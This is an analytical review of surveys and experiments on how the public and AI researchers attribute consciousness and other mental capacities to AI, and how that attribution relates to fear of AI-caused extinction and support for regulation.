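No study yet seems to have followed the same people for a year or more to find out whether chatbot use changes their beliefs about AI minds. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a plan for a study of how repeated encounters with AI shape attribution over time, which the study's researchers call the first empirical test of this. AIMS can't track how individuals' beliefs change, because it recruits new people for each wave.

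Some year-long studies of chatbot users do exist, and they show how such a test could work. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported more loneliness on a single question. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more. The same method would work for attribution, with a regression such as:

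attribution after a year = *a* + *b* × (attribution now) + *c* × (chatbot use now)

If *c* is above zero, heavy users end up attributing more mind to AI than light users who started with the same rating. Swapping attribution and use shows whether people who attribute more go on to use chatbots more. Both could be true. This is still less conclusive than an experiment, because an event such as a divorce could increase both chatbot use and attribution during the year.

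Keeping people in the study is also difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, about their well-being, and only 439 (37%) answered again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for who came back, but dropout could be a worse problem in a study of attribution. People who decide that the chatbot has no mind may lose interest in both the app and the survey, and attribution would then seem to grow with use among those who remain.

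## The 2024 survey comparing AI researchers with the public

In May 2024, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola, the philosopher David Chalmers and colleagues put the same questions to AI researchers and the public for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. This let them test a claim often made in news stories and papers about public attribution, that experts disagree with the public. The two groups gave surprisingly similar answers. Asked when an AI system would more likely than not have subjective experience, 18% of the public and 17% of AI researchers said that one already did.

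The team defined subjective experience as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view. This includes perceptions such as seeing and hearing, and feelings of pleasure and pain. The team asked whether *any* AI system has this ability, so respondents were not necessarily thinking of ChatGPT.

The team first published the results in 2025 and later revised them. The revision adds no new survey responses, so the results still describe opinion in May 2024. It counts 825 members of the public instead of 838, because twelve people failed an attention check and one left before reaching it. The main medians did not change, but a few averages moved slightly, such as the public's average year for an even chance of such a system, which went from 2172 to 2179.

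### Who answered

The team drew its AI researchers from people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It emailed a random selection of them, and 9,407 received the invitation. Of these, 582 answered at least the first question, a response rate of 6.2%. They received the equivalent of $50 for a survey that typically took half an hour.

A low response rate biases a survey most when the topic affects who replies. The invitation said only that the survey was about AI, so people fascinated by machine consciousness had no special reason to accept. Of those who went on to see the topic, 86% finished the survey. Still, the views of the other 94% of those invited are unknown.

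About 85% of the AI researchers who answered were men, 60% were aged 26 to 35, and 78% worked in universities. Only 94 worked in industry, so the results are weak evidence of what the people who build the most capable systems think. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying that group separately, along with philosophers and neuroscientists who study consciousness.

The team recruited the public sample through Prolific and matched it to the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Only 10.5% of the sample had never used generative AI, when more than three quarters of US adults had never tried ChatGPT. AIMS also found that people on Prolific are more likely than other Americans to rule out sentience in existing AI. The survey may therefore somewhat underestimate the true figures for the public.

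### Probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100

The team asked roughly half of the respondents how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by each of three dates. Everyone also estimated the chance that no such system would ever exist. The table gives the median answers, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

| Such a system exists | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
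| In 2024 | 1% (0–10%) | 5% (0–25%) |
| By 2034 | 25% (5–60%) | 30% (7–60%) |
| By 2100 | 70% (30–95%) | 60% (24–95%) |
| Never | 10% (1–50%) | 25% (3–70%) |

Opinions varied far more within each group than between the two groups. A quarter of the public put the chance of such a system by 2100 at 95% or higher, while another quarter put it at 24% or lower.

The groups' answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount for any date. The closest was 2024, where the public's average was 16% and the AI researchers' was 12%. That gap would be borderline on its own, but the team applied a stricter test because the survey compared the groups on many questions, and the gap did not pass it. The difference on "never" did pass, so the clearest disagreement about whether AI will have subjective experience is that the public is more sceptical than the AI researchers.

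The other respondents saw probabilities and gave a year for each. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. Respondents couldn't answer "never" in this version, so anyone who thought it impossible had to enter a year in the remote future or accept the question's premise.

Respondents also guessed how others would answer. AI researchers guessed that the public would put the chance of conscious AI by 2034 at about 50%, but the public's median was 30%. They also guessed 50% for other AI researchers, whose median was 25%. The public overestimated both groups' answers too. People seem to think others are more inclined to expect conscious AI than they are themselves, although the pattern was less consistent among respondents who gave years instead of probabilities.

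### Who attributes more to existing AI

Before reading the full definition of subjective experience, respondents considered eight mental capacities. For each, they chose the earliest year in which some AI system would more likely than not have it. The options were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never".

| Capacity | Public: already | AI researchers: already | Public: never | AI researchers: never |
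|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 59% | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| Perception and awareness | 25% | 41% | 18% | 2% |
| Subjective experience | 18% | 17% | 24% | 12% |
| Having and acting on desires | 14% | 26% | 27% | 6% |
| Self-awareness | 11% | 8% | 31% | 14% |
| Free will | 10% | 10% | 35% | 25% |
| Pleasure, pain and similar states | 6% | 11% | 47% | 21% |
| Emotions | 5% | 6% | 52% | 26% |

Intelligence was the only capacity that the public was clearly more likely than AI researchers to attribute to existing AI. Researchers were more likely to say that it perceives the world, has desires, or feels things like pleasure and pain. The gap on desires was 12 points, far too large to be chance. Desires belong to self-direction, the group of capacities most relevant to fears of AI escaping control.

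AI researchers may mean less by these words than the public does. Someone who trains programs to maximise a score might call the score a preference without supposing that the program feels any desire. The researchers may also have had different systems in mind, such as robots with cameras or programs that play games, while most of the public was probably thinking of chatbots.

Their answers about feeling also shifted during the survey. Near the start, 11% said that some AI was more likely than not already capable of pleasure, pain or similar states. Near the end, 254 of them estimated the chance that an AI able to feel pain and suffering existed in 2024, and the average was 5%. If 11% had still thought it more likely than not, the average would have been at least 5.5%, even with everyone else at zero:

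0.11 × 50% = 5.5%

Since many of the others answered above zero, some people must have become more doubtful, unless the 254 were unusual. The word "suffering" may have put them off, or half an hour of questions may have made them think harder.

In both groups, more respondents linked consciousness to self-awareness than to subjective experience, which is what most philosophers mean by the word. A third of respondents chose the capacities they thought consciousness requires. Among the public, 88% chose self-awareness and 51% chose subjective experience, compared with 79% and 53% of the AI researchers.

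### Whether the public attributes more than experts do

A survey can show whether the public attributes more consciousness to AI systems than a group of experts does, but not whether the public over-attributes it, because that requires knowing how much consciousness the systems have. The public and the AI researchers surveyed gave similar answers about subjective experience in existing AI.

Researchers who publish at AI conferences aren't necessarily experts on consciousness, and those who study it are divided. *AI and Consciousness* argues that many leading experts see a substantial chance of conscious AI in the near term. It also names prominent sceptics, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the linguist Emily Bender, who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. Peters writes that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. An expert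 can agree with that and still see a substantial chance of conscious AI within ten years, as someone who answered 1% for 2024 and 25% for 2034 presumably would.

The public and AI researchers differ more about what would count as evidence. For 13 tasks, respondents said whether an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. Most of the public thought an AI therapist (68%) or judge (61%) would need it, compared with 43% and 33% of AI researchers. Fewer thought an AI would need it to pass as a human in an online chat (31% of the public and 21% of AI researchers). An AI's statements about its own experience were very or extremely important to 48% of the public and 34% of AI researchers.

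These answers imply that as chatbots improve, the public should become more convinced than AI researchers that chatbots are conscious. Someone who thinks only a conscious being can pass as human has reason to conclude that a chatbot is conscious if they can't tell it from a person. But belief in AI sentience did not rise in AIMS between 2021 and 2026. People may drop the requirement once a machine meets it, much as few people now think that playing chess well requires a soul.

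AI researchers who used generative AI more often tended to expect AI with subjective experience sooner. Their median forecast for when there would be a 50% chance of such AI was 2043 among those who used generative AI more than once a day, and 2088 among those who had tried it once or twice and stopped. Among the public, use had no significant relationship with forecasts. The team explored many variables without correcting for the number of tests, so the result for AI researchers needs to be replicated. Enthusiasm about AI progress could also lead people both to use AI more and to expect advances sooner.

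The team also asked whether AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Among the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed, while 46% of AI researchers agreed. This suggests that most people would not find an AI with feelings reassuring, although 38% of the public agreed that such an AI could behave more morally. A person can hold both views, since an AI capable of kindness may also be capable of spite.

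Among the public, frequent users of AI were less likely to think that subjective experience would make an AI more dangerous. However, respondents were comparing two imaginary kinds of AI. Someone can agree that a conscious AI would be more dangerous while being sure that none exists, so the answers don't show whether people who attribute consciousness to today's AI are more afraid of it.

### How the answer format changes the result

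Published estimates of how many people believe in AI consciousness range from about 5% to 91%. In an interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. Much of the disagreement comes from which answers the researchers offered and which they counted.

| Question | What the figure counts | Result |
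|---|---|---|
| Is any existing AI sentient? (yes, no or not sure) | "Yes" | 17–19% |
| When will an AI more likely than not have subjective experience? | "2024" | 18% |
| How likely is it that such an AI exists today? (0–100%) | The median answer | 5% |
| How capable is ChatGPT of conscious experience? (1–100) | Any answer above 1 | 57–67% |
| How likely is it that AI could be conscious? (five options) | Any answer above "completely unlikely" | 91% |
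| Is AI consciousness possible in principle? | Those who think so | about 23% |

The 5% is the probability the median respondent gave, not a share of people, so it doesn't conflict with 18% of people thinking that such an AI probably exists.

The survey by Dreksler and colleagues is also consistent with the 57–67% of people who answered above zero in the 100-point surveys of ChatGPT. At least a quarter of the public gave a probability of zero for 2024 and at least half gave a higher number, so the share above zero must lie between a half and three quarters. A journalist could have reported the same answers as "the public sees a 5% chance of conscious AI" or "most people think AI may be conscious".

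The headline figure of two-thirds of people included anyone who gave a number above zero. By the same misleading count, at least half of AI researchers also attribute some possibility of consciousness to AI, since their median answer for 2024 was 1%.

The 91% comes from an even more demanding standard for saying no, since someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance can't honestly tick "completely unlikely".

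Offering a "not sure" option also affects the results. In late 2024, 11% of AIMS respondents on Prolific said that some existing AI was sentient and 25% weren't sure. Dreksler and colleagues told unsure people to give their best guess, and 18% of their Prolific sample chose "2024" as the date for subjective experience in AI. If the extra seven points came from people who would otherwise have said "not sure", roughly a quarter of the unsure lean towards yes. This estimate is rough because the two surveys used different wording.

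Wording alone can change a result as much as format does. On the same question with the same four options, 18% of the public answered "already" for subjective experience but 6% did for pleasure, pain and similar states, and a headline about AI "sentience" could use either figure.

The figure of 23% is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 24% of the public said AI would never have subjective experience, which leaves 76% who expect it at some point. One likely reason is that the survey asked when this would happen, and three of the four options were dates. People who have never considered whether a machine could be conscious may accept the suggestion that it will happen eventually. Caviola was describing these people, and they may well say no if asked directly whether it is possible.

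AIMS falls in between, with 35% of its main sample saying in late 2024 that sentient AI is possible. If only 23% of the public thought AI consciousness possible, and 17–19% thought it already existed, then most people who accepted the possibility would also think it had happened. It seems more likely that many people have no settled view and that their answers depend partly on how the question is asked.

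The best estimate is that a little under one in five people lean towards thinking that some AI is conscious. The yes-or-no question and the more-likely-than-not question both give about that figure. The 100-point scale is better for detecting small differences between people, such as users and non-users of companion apps.

### Whether an answer expresses a belief

People who say yes may not believe it, because that answer can express attitudes ranging from pretence to delusion. Peters points out that surveys, including the one by Dreksler and colleagues, still treat people's answers as their beliefs.

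Peters gives the example of the company behind Replika, which markets the chatbot as an "empathetic friend" that cares but says on one of its help pages that Replika is not sentient.

Survey respondents have less to gain than a company does, but they too can say something without relying on it. Different attitudes would show up in different follow-up questions:

| Attitude | What sets it apart | A way to detect it |
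|---|---|---|
| Giving the expected answer | The person says it only where it seems expected | Vary at random which answer the introduction makes seem normal |
| Playing along | The person may believe the opposite | Ask separately whether the chatbot *seems* conscious and whether it *is* |
| Treating it as true to be safe | The person chooses to act as if it were true, without judging that it is | Ask whether they think it's true or are being cautious |
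| Half believing | The person sincerely says yes, but their automatic reactions say no | Time how quickly they pair chatbots with words like "aware" and "unaware" |
| Believing, but open to evidence | The person changes their mind when they learn more | Give evidence against it and ask again |
| Believing in spite of the evidence | The person explains the evidence away | Give evidence against it, ask again and ask for reasons |

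In a month-long experiment, Kirk and colleagues measured how conscious AI seems to people separately from whether they believe it is conscious. A warm chatbot raised the first rating about twice as much as the second, a difference that would not have shown up with a single question.

Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents how confident they would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The public's median was 67%, and only about a quarter gave a figure of 40% or lower. Few people, then, seem inclined to treat AI as conscious just in case.

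People could also answer *no* because they think it's the expected answer. In the 2026 wave of AIMS, almost 70% said that most people important to them think AI can't have feelings. Someone in that position may not admit to suspecting that ChatGPT is conscious. Surveys would need to test whether denials are sincere as well.

Dreksler and colleagues warn that many respondents may never have thought about the subject and may make up an answer on the spot. On a 100-point scale, average confidence in their own forecasts was 53 for the public and 52 for the AI researchers. Researchers can't encourage sincere answers here by paying for correct ones, because nobody can check which are correct. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would be more useful. If a person answers 5% in May and 40% in June, with no new information in between, we can't learn much about what they believe from either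 answer.

Asking for a probability solves one of the problems that Peters raises. Two people can agree about the evidence but disagree about how much evidence it takes to call a chatbot conscious. Someone who worries about overlooking a being that can suffer will say yes at a lower level of confidence than someone who worries about mistaking a machine for a conscious being. A yes-or-no answer therefore mixes people's estimate of the chances with their fear of each mistake. Asking for a probability separates the two, at least for people who are comfortable with probabilities.

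The difference between saying that a chatbot has a mind and believing it also affects any comparison of attribution with fear. A Replika user who calls the chatbot conscious because doing so makes the conversation more enjoyable has no reason to worry about its motives. If many respondents are like that, a survey could find little connection between attribution and worry about catastrophe, even if people who believe that AI has a mind of its own are much more worried than everyone else.

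## The 2023 survey that measured mind attribution and fear of extinction together

In a supplement to AIMS run between May and July 2023, the Sentience Institute asked 1,099 US adults how much of a mind current LLMs have and whether AI is likely to cause human extinction. The results are the most direct evidence so far on whether people who attribute more mind to AI also worry more about catastrophe. On average, they worried less. However, the institute's score for attributed mind counts friendliness and safe goals as well as power-seeking, so people who think LLMs have goals of their own could still be more afraid than everyone else.

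### How the researchers measured attribution and fear

Respondents rated current LLMs, "those that exist in 2023, like ChatGPT", from 0 to 100 on 14 capacities. Four were the thinking and feeling items from the main AIMS survey. The other ten included seeking power, deciding their own goals and being friendly with humans. A 2022 paper on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, inspired some of these ten. The researchers averaged all 14 ratings into one index of mind attribution.

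They measured fear in two ways. One was perceived threat, based on the main survey's three statements that robots and AIs may be harmful. The other, the AI risk index, comes closer to catastrophic risk concern. It averages people's answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), to the statements that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world today. Agreeing with the statement about control means less worry, so the researchers reversed it:

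risk = [(8 − control) + extinction + safety] / 3

The statement about safety is the weakest part of this index, because people can agree with it when they mainly worry about scams or chatbots harming children. Someone who is certain that humanity will stay in control (7, reverse-scored as 1) and that AI won't cause extinction (1), but thinks safety is very important (7), scores (1 + 1 + 7) / 3 = 3. Someone who is only mildly confident about control and extinction, and doesn't consider safety a leading issue, can get the same score.

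As in the main survey, the questions about minds and the questions about danger refer to different systems. People rated the LLMs of 2023, but the statement about control refers to "powerful" AI, and the median guess was that superintelligence was still five years away, according to the Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*.

### How many people expected extinction

Anthis and colleagues report that, among people who had an opinion, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, 57.2% that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, and 72.4% that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world. The first two figures add up to 105.1%, so if the same people had opinions on both statements, at least 5% of them agreed with both. Perhaps they imagine somebody deliberately using AI to cause extinction, or perhaps they agree with most statements they read.

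The 47.9% includes people who only somewhat agreed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same responses and reports an average answer of 3.86, just below the midpoint of 4. The percentage also leaves out people with no opinion. If 11% of the sample had no opinion, as was the average for the harm statements in 2021, about 43% of all respondents agreed that extinction is likely.

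The researchers also copied a question from the polling company YouGov about how concerned people were that AI could end the human race. Anthis and colleagues found that 51.5% were concerned, compared with 46% when YouGov asked in April 2023. The AIMS survey was largely about the dangers of AI, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that its focus on risk and safety could have influenced people's answers. The two samples also came from different panels, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that concern grew between the two surveys.

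Nearly as many people called extinction likely as were concerned about it, which is odd because people who worry about a house fire don't usually think their house is likely to burn down. Many respondents may have used both questions to express general unease about AI. If so, fewer than 47.9% would put the chance of extinction above one half when asked for a number.

### How much mind people saw in LLMs

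Anthis and colleagues report that people gave LLMs an average of 44.1 out of 100 for seeking power, 42.8 for having their own motivations and 41.6 for deciding their own goals. LLMs averaged 41.7 for understanding human values and 31.9 for having feelings. People therefore rated LLMs higher for seeking power than for having feelings, and about the same for seeking power as for understanding human values.

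These ratings are hard to take at face value. In the same year, only 10% of people said that ChatGPT was sentient, while 37% were not sure and 53% said it was not, according to the Sentience Institute. Someone with no idea whether an LLM seeks power may well pick a number near the middle of the scale. But that can't explain the whole rating. If 37% of people had picked 50 for this reason, the rest would still have averaged about 41:

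(44.1 − 0.37 × 50) / 0.63 ≈ 41

Some of the rest may have been speaking figuratively. Others may have been thinking of the companies behind the chatbots, which do seek commercial power.

The rating for feelings is also much higher than the average of 12 that Colombatto and colleagues found a year later for ChatGPT's capacity for experience. But their respondents came from Prolific, where ratings of AI minds are lower, and rated specific emotions instead of "feelings" in general.

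### Three groups of capacities

The Sentience Institute ran a factor analysis of the 14 ratings to see which capacities people treat as belonging together. Three underlying scores fitted the ratings better than one or two. The misfit was 0.174 with one score, 0.117 with two and 0.060 with three, on a common measure where 0.08 or less counts as good. A single scale from "no mind" to "full mind" therefore describes people's views of LLMs badly.

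The table gives the *loadings*, which measure how closely each capacity is related to each group. A loading near 1 means the capacity belongs almost entirely to that group, and a loading near 0 means it has little connection to the group.

| Capacity | Thinking and relating | Self-direction | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to goals that are safe for humans | 0.87 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Rationality | 0.85 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
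| Friendliness to humans | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Analytical thinking | 0.79 | 0.21 | −0.31 |
| Upholding what humans value | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Understanding what humans value | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Awareness of their situation | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Self-control | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Being self-aware | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Power-seeking | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Motivations of their own | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
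| Choosing their own goals | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Feelings | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Emotions | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The institute calls the first group cognitive-relational and the third affective-experiential. Self-awareness belongs about equally to the first two groups. Self-control, worded in the survey as "controlling themselves", goes mainly with rationality and friendliness, so respondents probably took it to mean restraint rather than self-direction.

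Seeing AI as friendly correlated with seeing it as able to think analytically, but hardly at all with seeing it as having feelings. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people find an AI with feelings less frightening because it seems friendly. Respondents apparently thought of friendliness as good behaviour, which doesn't require feelings.

Self-direction was also separate from feeling in the AIMS supplement. In the video experiments by Chen and colleagues, intentions and free will fell into the same group as emotions. But those researchers didn't ask about seeking power, and the groups found by factor analysis depend on the questions asked. The AIMS supplement's third group is also thinly measured, because the survey included only two items about feeling.

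The first group may also partly measure approval. It contains almost everything on the list that people would want from a machine, such as reason, good values and safe goals. Someone who likes ChatGPT could rate it highly on all of these without thinking hard about any of them.

Although the groups are distinct, people who gave high ratings in one tended to give high ratings in the others. The published loadings show this indirectly. If the groups were unrelated, the squared loadings in the first column would add up to the variation that the institute reports for that group. They add up to 4.8, but the institute reports 5.5, and overlap between the groups accounts for the difference. The loadings in all three columns imply that self-direction has a correlation of about 0.6 with thinking and relating, and that feeling has a correlation of about 0.5 with each of the other two groups.

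### People who attributed more mind were less afraid

The Sentience Institute found two clusters of attitudes. In the first, people who scored high on the AI risk index also tended to see AI as threatening and to support bans on developing technologies such as sentient AI. In the second, people who attributed more mind to LLMs tended to trust AI more, feel more positive emotions towards it, and care more about how people treat it. The measures in one cluster correlated negatively with those in the other, so people who attributed more mind to LLMs tended to see less risk of catastrophe and less threat of harm.

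The institute published the coefficients in a colour-coded grid, but its written discussion covers only their direction, not their size. With this many respondents, even a negligible correlation of −0.06 would be statistically significant. A correlation of −0.3 would still leave many people who attribute a lot of mind to LLMs and are also very worried.

The negative direction of the correlation is still informative. People who tend to agree with statements and give high ratings would score high on both attributed mind and perceived threat, which would push the correlation upwards. This habit can't have produced the negative correlation, and the real link may be somewhat more negative than the measured one. When asking which AI companies and systems people had heard of, the institute included invented ones, such as "Talos Systems". To check for the effect of careless yes-saying, a researcher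 could recalculate the correlation without the people who claimed to know them.

The more serious problem is that the index of attributed mind has 14 items, and four of them are understanding human values, upholding human values, maintaining human-safe goals and being friendly with humans. Someone who thinks that LLMs maintain human-safe goals has come close to saying that they aren't dangerous. Part of the negative correlation may therefore follow almost by definition, and have little to do with whether people think LLMs have minds.

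### What the average can hide

Nine of the 14 capacities belong mainly to thinking and relating, three to self-direction and two to feeling. Since the index is a plain average, thinking and relating make up 64% of it and self-direction only 21%. The index could therefore be associated with less fear even if people who think that LLMs want power are more afraid than others.

The following numbers are invented to show how this can happen. Each capacity column gives the person's average rating for that group of capacities, and fear is their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI is likely to cause extinction.

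| Invented person | Thinking and relating (9 items) | Self-direction (3 items) | Feeling (2 items) | Whole index | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 20 | 20 | 26 | 4 |
| Ben | 30 | 50 | 20 | 33 | 6 |
| Cara | 70 | 40 | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Dan | 70 | 70 | 20 | 63 | 5 |

Ann's index, for example, is (9 × 30 + 3 × 20 + 2 × 20) / 14 ≈ 26. Ann and Ben agree about how clever and friendly LLMs are, but Ben thinks they have more of a will of their own and is more afraid. Cara and Dan differ in the same way. Across all four people, self-direction has a correlation of 0.42 with fear. But the whole index has a correlation of −0.32 with fear, because cleverness and friendliness make up most of the index, and Cara and Dan, who think LLMs are cleverer and friendlier than Ann and Ben do, are less afraid on average.

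One link in the survey's actual results changes direction in a similar way. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted governments more as part of the AI system were less likely to support slowing AI development (*r* = −0.28). But these people also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself more, and both kinds of trust went with opposing a slowdown. Among people with similar demographics and the same trust in companies and AI, those who trusted governments more were slightly *more* likely to support a slowdown.

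We can't assume that self-direction works like this in the real data. Since the groups overlap, people who think that LLMs have their own goals also tend to think they are rational and friendly. Suppose that thinking and relating has a correlation of −0.3 with fear. Its correlation of about 0.6 with self-direction would then give self-direction a correlation of −0.18 with fear (0.6 × −0.3), even if self-direction made no difference to anyone. Any frightening effect of self-direction would have to cancel this before the simple correlation could turn positive. So a better test would put all three groups into one regression:

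fear = *a* + *b*₁ × (thinking and relating) + *b*₂ × (self-direction) + *b*₃ × (feeling)

If *b*₂ is above zero, then among people who think LLMs are equally clever, friendly and capable of feeling, those who attribute more self-direction to them are more afraid. A negative *b*₃ would support the idea that believing LLMs have feelings reassures people.

No one appears to have published this regression, or even the simple correlation between self-direction and fear. The Sentience Institute suggested it as a topic for future research, and Bullock and colleagues left attributed mind out of their analysis. But Pauketat and colleagues have put the individual responses online, so a researcher could answer the question without running a new survey.

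### Trust as a possible explanation

The Sentience Institute suggests that fear might make people less willing to see a mind in LLMs, or that seeing a mind in them might make people less afraid. Someone who sees AI as a threat may not want to credit it with reason or good values, and someone who finds ChatGPT thoughtful may stop imagining it as a cold machine. Pauketat and colleagues later ran experiments to test for causes, varying autonomy and sentience separately.

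A general trust in AI could also produce the correlation without either of these effects, by leading people to attribute more mind to AI and see less danger in it. Bullock and colleagues measured trust with four statements, such as "I trust chatbots", and found a correlation of −0.43 between trust and perceived risk. According to the institute, people who trusted AI more also attributed more mind to LLMs. If the correlation between trust and attributed mind were 0.5, for example, trust alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2 between attributed mind and perceived risk (0.5 × −0.43).

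The survey also suggests that people can like AI and fear it at the same time. Those who agreed more strongly that "reality matches science fiction" saw slightly more risk in AI, but they also trusted it more and felt more positive about it. Science fiction has friendly robots as well as murderous ones, so people who think it is coming true may expect both.

Bullock and colleagues used the same 1,099 people, so their results on trust and risk don't independently support the negative correlation. Their risk index also differs from the institute's, because they averaged the statement about extinction with the three statements about harm to oneself, people in the USA and future generations.

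Combining them has one advantage, because it shows how closely worry about extinction goes with perceived threat in general. Bullock and colleagues report a reliability (Cronbach's α) of 0.88 for the four statements. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r* between them,

α = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With *k* = 4 and α = 0.88, *r* is about 0.65. The three harm statements are probably more closely related to each other than to the statement about extinction, so the correlation between perceived threat and expecting extinction may be somewhat weaker than 0.65. Still, in this survey at least, perceived threat is a reasonable stand-in for catastrophic risk concern. The threat measures in the main AIMS waves are therefore more useful for studying fear of catastrophe than one might expect from their mild wording.

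### Who attributes mind and who is afraid

The Sentience Institute's eight indices included attributed mind, perceived threat and AI risk. Age, gender, political orientation, being religious and exposure to AI each predicted at least five of them. Anthis and colleagues found that experience with AI and exposure to it in the media were the strongest predictors of people's attitudes, and that older people attributed less mind to AI.

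Exposure to AI probably explains little of why attribution goes with less fear. People who use and read about AI might both see more mind in it and worry less, but Bullock and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation between exposure and perceived risk (−0.11). Even if exposure had a correlation of 0.5 with attributed mind, it would produce a correlation of only about −0.06 between attribution and fear. Trust is a much better candidate. Exposure had a correlation of 0.49 with trust in AI, so people who encounter AI more seem to differ from others much more in how far they trust it than in how dangerous they think it is.

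The correlation between exposure and risk is also evidence against Gault's claim that people become more afraid of the future as they interact more with AI. However, as in the main survey, the measure of exposure combines using AI with reading and watching things about it. Neither group of researchers reports separate results for chatbot use.

### How fear relates to support for regulation

Fear of AI was strongly linked to what people wanted governments to do about it. Bullock and colleagues compared support for slowing AI development with support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on the data centres needed to train it and on sentient AI. The Sentience Institute reports that 71% of people supported government regulation to slow AI and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans.

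Bullock and colleagues predicted this support in three steps. Demographics and exposure explained 6–8% of the variation between people. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. In the last step, an increase of one standard deviation (the typical spread of people's answers) in perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans. The same increase in trust in AI went with 0.18 less support for a slowdown and 0.16 less for bans.

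These links are strong for a survey of individuals, but that may be partly because the questions are similar. Someone who has just agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction would look inconsistent if they opposed slowing it down. The researchers checked that a single underlying score didn't account for most of the variation in the answers, but they say this check isn't conclusive.

People's confidence in control also depended on who would be in control. Of those with an opinion, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, but only 27% of respondents trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions, and 23% trusted the creators of LLMs to put safety ahead of profits. A person can fear catastrophe because companies are careless, without attributing any motives to the AI. The risk index doesn't separate this fear from the fear of an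 AI that wants power, and only the second should depend much on attributing a mind to the AI.

### Fear of extinction in 2026

Concern about extinction has since grown, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide on the risks of AI in general, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans calling them very serious.

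The change is a reason to be careful with correlations from 2023. In the AIMS supplement, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans on advanced AI, and political orientation was not significantly associated with support for a slowdown. If fear of AI now depends more on politics, its link with mind attribution may have changed as well. Seeing minds in chatbots also seems unlikely to explain the rise in concern, unless only liberals began to see them.

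A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026 found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The figure in the AIMS supplement was 51.5%, but the wording differs, so the gap doesn't measure how much concern has grown. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

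However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. If attributing self-direction to AI makes people more afraid, the effect should show up most clearly in answers to a question like this. The AIMS statement about extinction would be a weaker test, because someone can agree with it while thinking only of what humans might do with AI.

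## Experiments on whether a more mindlike AI seems more threatening

Unlike the surveys, experiments can show whether seeing a mind in AI makes people more or less afraid of it, because researchers can tell some participants that a machine has feelings or goals and tell others that it has none. People feel uneasy about machines that seem to have feelings, and they see machines that act on their own as slightly more harmful. But researchers have mostly measured reactions other than fear of catastrophe.

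### Robots and computers before ChatGPT

In 1970, Masahiro Mori suggested that robots become more likable as they look more human, but only up to a point, after which they become unnerving. Mori called this dip in liking the *uncanny valley*. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that a humanlike face is unnerving because it makes people see a mind behind it, particularly one that can feel.

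They first showed 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, and others saw only the wiring at its back. On a scale from 1 to 5, average unease was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who saw the face thought Kaspar was more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control.

In the next experiment, which showed no face, 45 people each read one of three descriptions of "the Delta-Cray supercomputer". Average unease was 1.22 when the computer was only powerful, 1.36 when it could plan ahead and control itself, and 3.27 when it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. The gap between the first and last figures is more than four times the typical spread of answers within a group. Effects that large are very rare in psychology, and with about 15 people per description, the exact size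 is unreliable. Some people may also have been reacting to the oddness of a computer that feels hunger.

Gray and Wegner then described a man to another 44 people. A man who couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear made them more uneasy (2.88) than a man who couldn't plan (1.98) or a normal man (1.88). The researchers suggest that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and are unsettled when either expectation fails. If so, people could be uneasy about a feeling machine without believing it is dangerous.

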